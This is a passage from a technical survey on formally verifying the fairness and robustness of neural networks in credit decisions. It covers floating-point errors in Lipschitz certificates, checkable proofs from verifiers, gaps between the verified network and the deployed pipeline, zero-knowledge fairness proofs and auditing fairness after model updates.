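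The danger seems small for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that other researchers had formally proved correct on the assumption that the network computes exactly. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the gap between the winning class's score and another class's score can change as the input changes. If the gap is larger than L·ε for every other class, no input change within distance ε can flip the decision. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search at the radii researchers normally use found none.

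Murray then changed the weights so that rounding errors became about a million times larger, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The search now refuted between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates at the usual radii. Rounding is therefore a bigger concern for a buyer who doesn't trust the seller than for a lender who trained its own network.

Murray solves this by calculating how much rounding could change the gap for any input within ε, and requiring the gap to exceed L·ε by at least that much. On HIGGS, a physics dataset with 28 numerical features, this stricter check certified 76.8% of 500,000 records, down from 82.9%. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised the share to 81.6%. The checks took 4 to 14 milliseconds per record. In 64-bit arithmetic the stricter check lost no certificates, and a small credit network could easily run in that format.

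### Proofs that another program can check

Verifiers also contain programming errors, as the competition results showed. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such quick test when a verifier reports that none exists. Some verifiers therefore write out a proof for a separate, simpler program called a proof checker.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, explain the format. The verifier assumes that a counterexample exists and derives a contradiction. Take the applicant with education of 0.7 and hours of 0.5, and let s be anything from 0 to 1. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so the network's equations are

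- f − h₁ + h₂ = −0.6
- h₁ − 0.2s = 1.2
- h₂ − 0.2s = 0.5

A refusal would require f to be below zero, but if we multiply the equations by 1, 1 and −1 and add them, we get f = 0.1. The list (1, 1, −1) is the proof, and the checker only has to multiply and add to confirm it, however the verifier found it. If the verifier has split neurons into on and off cases, the proof contains one list for each final case, and the checker also confirms that these cover every possibility.

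A checker can use exact fractions, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) includes a proof that the time to check one list grows in proportion to the size of the problem. But the number of cases and intermediate steps can make proofs extremely large. Isac and colleagues remove steps that the conclusion doesn't use. Their best method shrank proofs by 37% to 82% on average, but made verification 7% to 20% slower.

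The checker must also be correct. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote one in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving facts about them. They proved that its core, which checks lists like the one above, is correct, but have not yet proved this for the whole program. Their checker is slower than the original, which used floating-point arithmetic.

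Verifiers that simplify a network to save time need an extra proof that the simplification is safe. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) presents the first method for producing one. Researchers can also prove parts of a verifier correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the algorithm that divides up the inputs in the verifier VERAPAK.

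General-purpose solvers make mistakes as well. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found errors in three proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3, which sometimes reported that a problem had no solution when it had one. Fairify relies on Z3, so such an error there would produce a false proof of fairness, though Philipp does not show that this has happened. Philipp also extended Z3 to write a certificate for each "no solution" answer, and had AI agents build verified checkers for these certificates. In the main test, the checkers accepted the certificates for all 3,726 queries, which came from checking ordinary software.

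### What lies outside the proved network

A lender's system cleans the applicant's data, encodes it as numbers, runs the network, applies a threshold and may pass the result to a member of staff. A proof about the network covers only one of these steps, so the system can be unfair even if the proof is correct.

| Part of the system | How unfairness can enter |
|---|---|
| Data cleaning | The program replaces missing education values with the average for the applicant's sex. If the averages are 0.58 and 0.62, the example network refuses one sex and approves the other. |
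| Encoding | The program rescales weekly hours to a mean of zero. Some values are then negative, and the proof covers only values from 0 to 1. |
| Conversion | The verifier checks an exported copy of the network that differs from the one in use. |
| Threshold | An applicant would score 0.1 as a man and 0.05 as a woman. Both scores lead to approval with a threshold of 0, but only one does if the lender raises it to 0.08. |
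| Human review | Staff overturn refusals more often for one group. |

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "embedding gap" for the difference between meaningful data and the numbers a network receives, and "implementation gap" for the difference between the verified network and the program that runs. It also points out that VNN-LIB, the standard format for stating properties, can refer to only one network at a time and cannot express properties of pairs without special tools. Someone therefore has to translate a fairness property before a verifier can check it, and a mistake in the translation produces a certificate for a different property.

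Conversion can go wrong when an export tool records only the operations that the network performed in one run. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a single definition of the network both to run it and to prove facts about it. It can also check certificates from outside verifiers against that definition, but it still depends on unverified code for graphics processors.

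A developer can prove that if two records differ only in sensitive attributes, they still differ only in those attributes after cleaning and encoding. For a single applicant, the developer can also run the flip test on the complete automated system instead of the network alone. If the test tries every value of the sensitive attribute and the system is deterministic, a pass also covers rounding, encoding and the threshold. Human review still needs separate monitoring.

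### A certificate for a secret network

Lenders often keep their networks confidential, so an applicant cannot run a verifier or know whether the lender used the certified network. Yadav and colleagues' system, FairProof, addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that it knows a secret with a stated property, without revealing anything else about the secret. Here the secret is the network's weights. An honest lender can always convince the applicant of a true claim, and a dishonest lender has a negligible chance of convincing the applicant of a false one.

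The procedure has six steps:

1. The lender publishes a commitment to the weights. This is a string that reveals nothing about them, but the lender cannot later claim that it stands for different weights. The numbers of layers and neurons are public.
2. The lender prepares for later searches. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into regions, and within each region the score is linear. The lender computes a sample point in every region and on every wall between regions.
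3. An applicant submits a record. For each value of the sensitive attribute, the lender starts in the region that contains the record and works outwards, always taking the nearest remaining wall, until it reaches one where the decision changes.
4. The lender reports the decision and the smallest distance found, which is the fairness radius.
5. The lender proves in zero knowledge that it started in the right region, measured the distances correctly, took the walls in the right order and stopped at the decision boundary. The proof also shows that the decision came from the committed weights.
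6. The applicant checks the proof.

The lender keeps the proof short by measuring the distance to the flat surface that contains a wall instead of the distance to the wall. For a surface **a**·**x** = b, this distance is |b − **a**·**x**| / ‖**a**‖. It is never larger than the distance to the wall, so the reported radius may be too small but never too large.

None of the published steps compares the person's decisions under different values of the sensitive attribute s, and the smallest radius establishes fairness only if those decisions match. An applicant could therefore receive a valid proof of a positive radius even though changing s flips the decision. The lender could fix this by also proving the decision for each value of s.

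Yadav and colleagues tested the system on the census data, German Credit and a dataset of credit card defaults. The sensitive attribute was sex, except in German Credit, where it was whether the applicant was a foreign worker. The times below are averages over 100 records.

| Dataset | Neurons in the two hidden layers | Minutes per query | Minutes of advance proof work |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 2 and 4 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
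| German Credit | 4 and 2 | 4.90 | 3.61 |
| Card defaults | 2 and 4 | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Card defaults | 4 and 2 | 3.52 | 2.31 |
| Census | 4 and 2 | 3.94 | 1.72 |
| Census | 8 and 2 | 3.94 | 1.34 |

Checking a proof takes seconds, and a proof for German Credit is 43.5 kilobytes. But the largest network Yadav and colleagues tested has ten hidden neurons, as many as the smallest of the twelve census networks that Biswas and Rajan collected. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be impractical for very large models. They also did not implement the commitment, leaving it to existing tools.

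The proof reveals only the decision, the radius, and how many walls the search passed. But the radius gives a minimum distance to the decision boundary, so someone who submitted many records could gradually map part of the lender's rule.

*TAO* (2025) presents a way to check whether a provider ran the network it claims to have run. Different hardware rounds differently, so the method accepts results within a tolerance for each operation. If two parties disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. The method can confirm which network ran, but not that the network is fair.

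### Checking again after an update

If the lender changes even one weight, it has to make a new commitment, and it also has to repeat the preparation because the regions change with the weights. Earlier proofs remain valid for decisions made with the old network, so an applicant needs to know which commitment applied on the day of the decision. If the lender had a box of safe parameters, it could in principle commit to the box as well and prove in zero knowledge that the new weights lie inside it, but Yadav and colleagues did not build this.

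An auditor who sees only a sample of decisions needs a different approach. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies group fairness, mainly statistical parity, measured as the gap between two groups' approval rates. The model's owner gives the auditor a random sample of records with the current model's decisions, and states which models might replace it. The owner can then switch to any of these models that has the same gap as the current one, even if many individual decisions change. An earlier approach required an updated model to make the same predictions on the audit's test records, which left almost no room to change the model.

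In weak auditing, the auditor estimates the gap and finds one permitted replacement. In strong auditing, the auditor has to find every permitted replacement. Both allow a small error and a small chance of failure.

The number of records needed depends on how many models the owner might choose. For K models, a standard statistical bound, Hoeffding's inequality, shows that

n = 2 ln(4K/β) / ε²

randomly chosen people from each group are enough to estimate every model's gap to within ε, with probability at least 1 − β. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 3,500 people per group for one model and about 14,600 for a million models.

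Ajarra and Basu prove that any finite set of models can be audited in both the weak and the strong sense. For infinite sets, such as all possible weights of a network, they define the SP dimension, which measures how flexible the set is for auditing statistical parity. Some infinite sets are so flexible that no fixed number of records is enough to audit them.

Preserving a gap does not make a model fair or protect individuals. In the bank example, an updated model could reject all 40 women whom the bank had approved and approve 40 others, even selecting them by race, and the gap would still be 30 percentage points.
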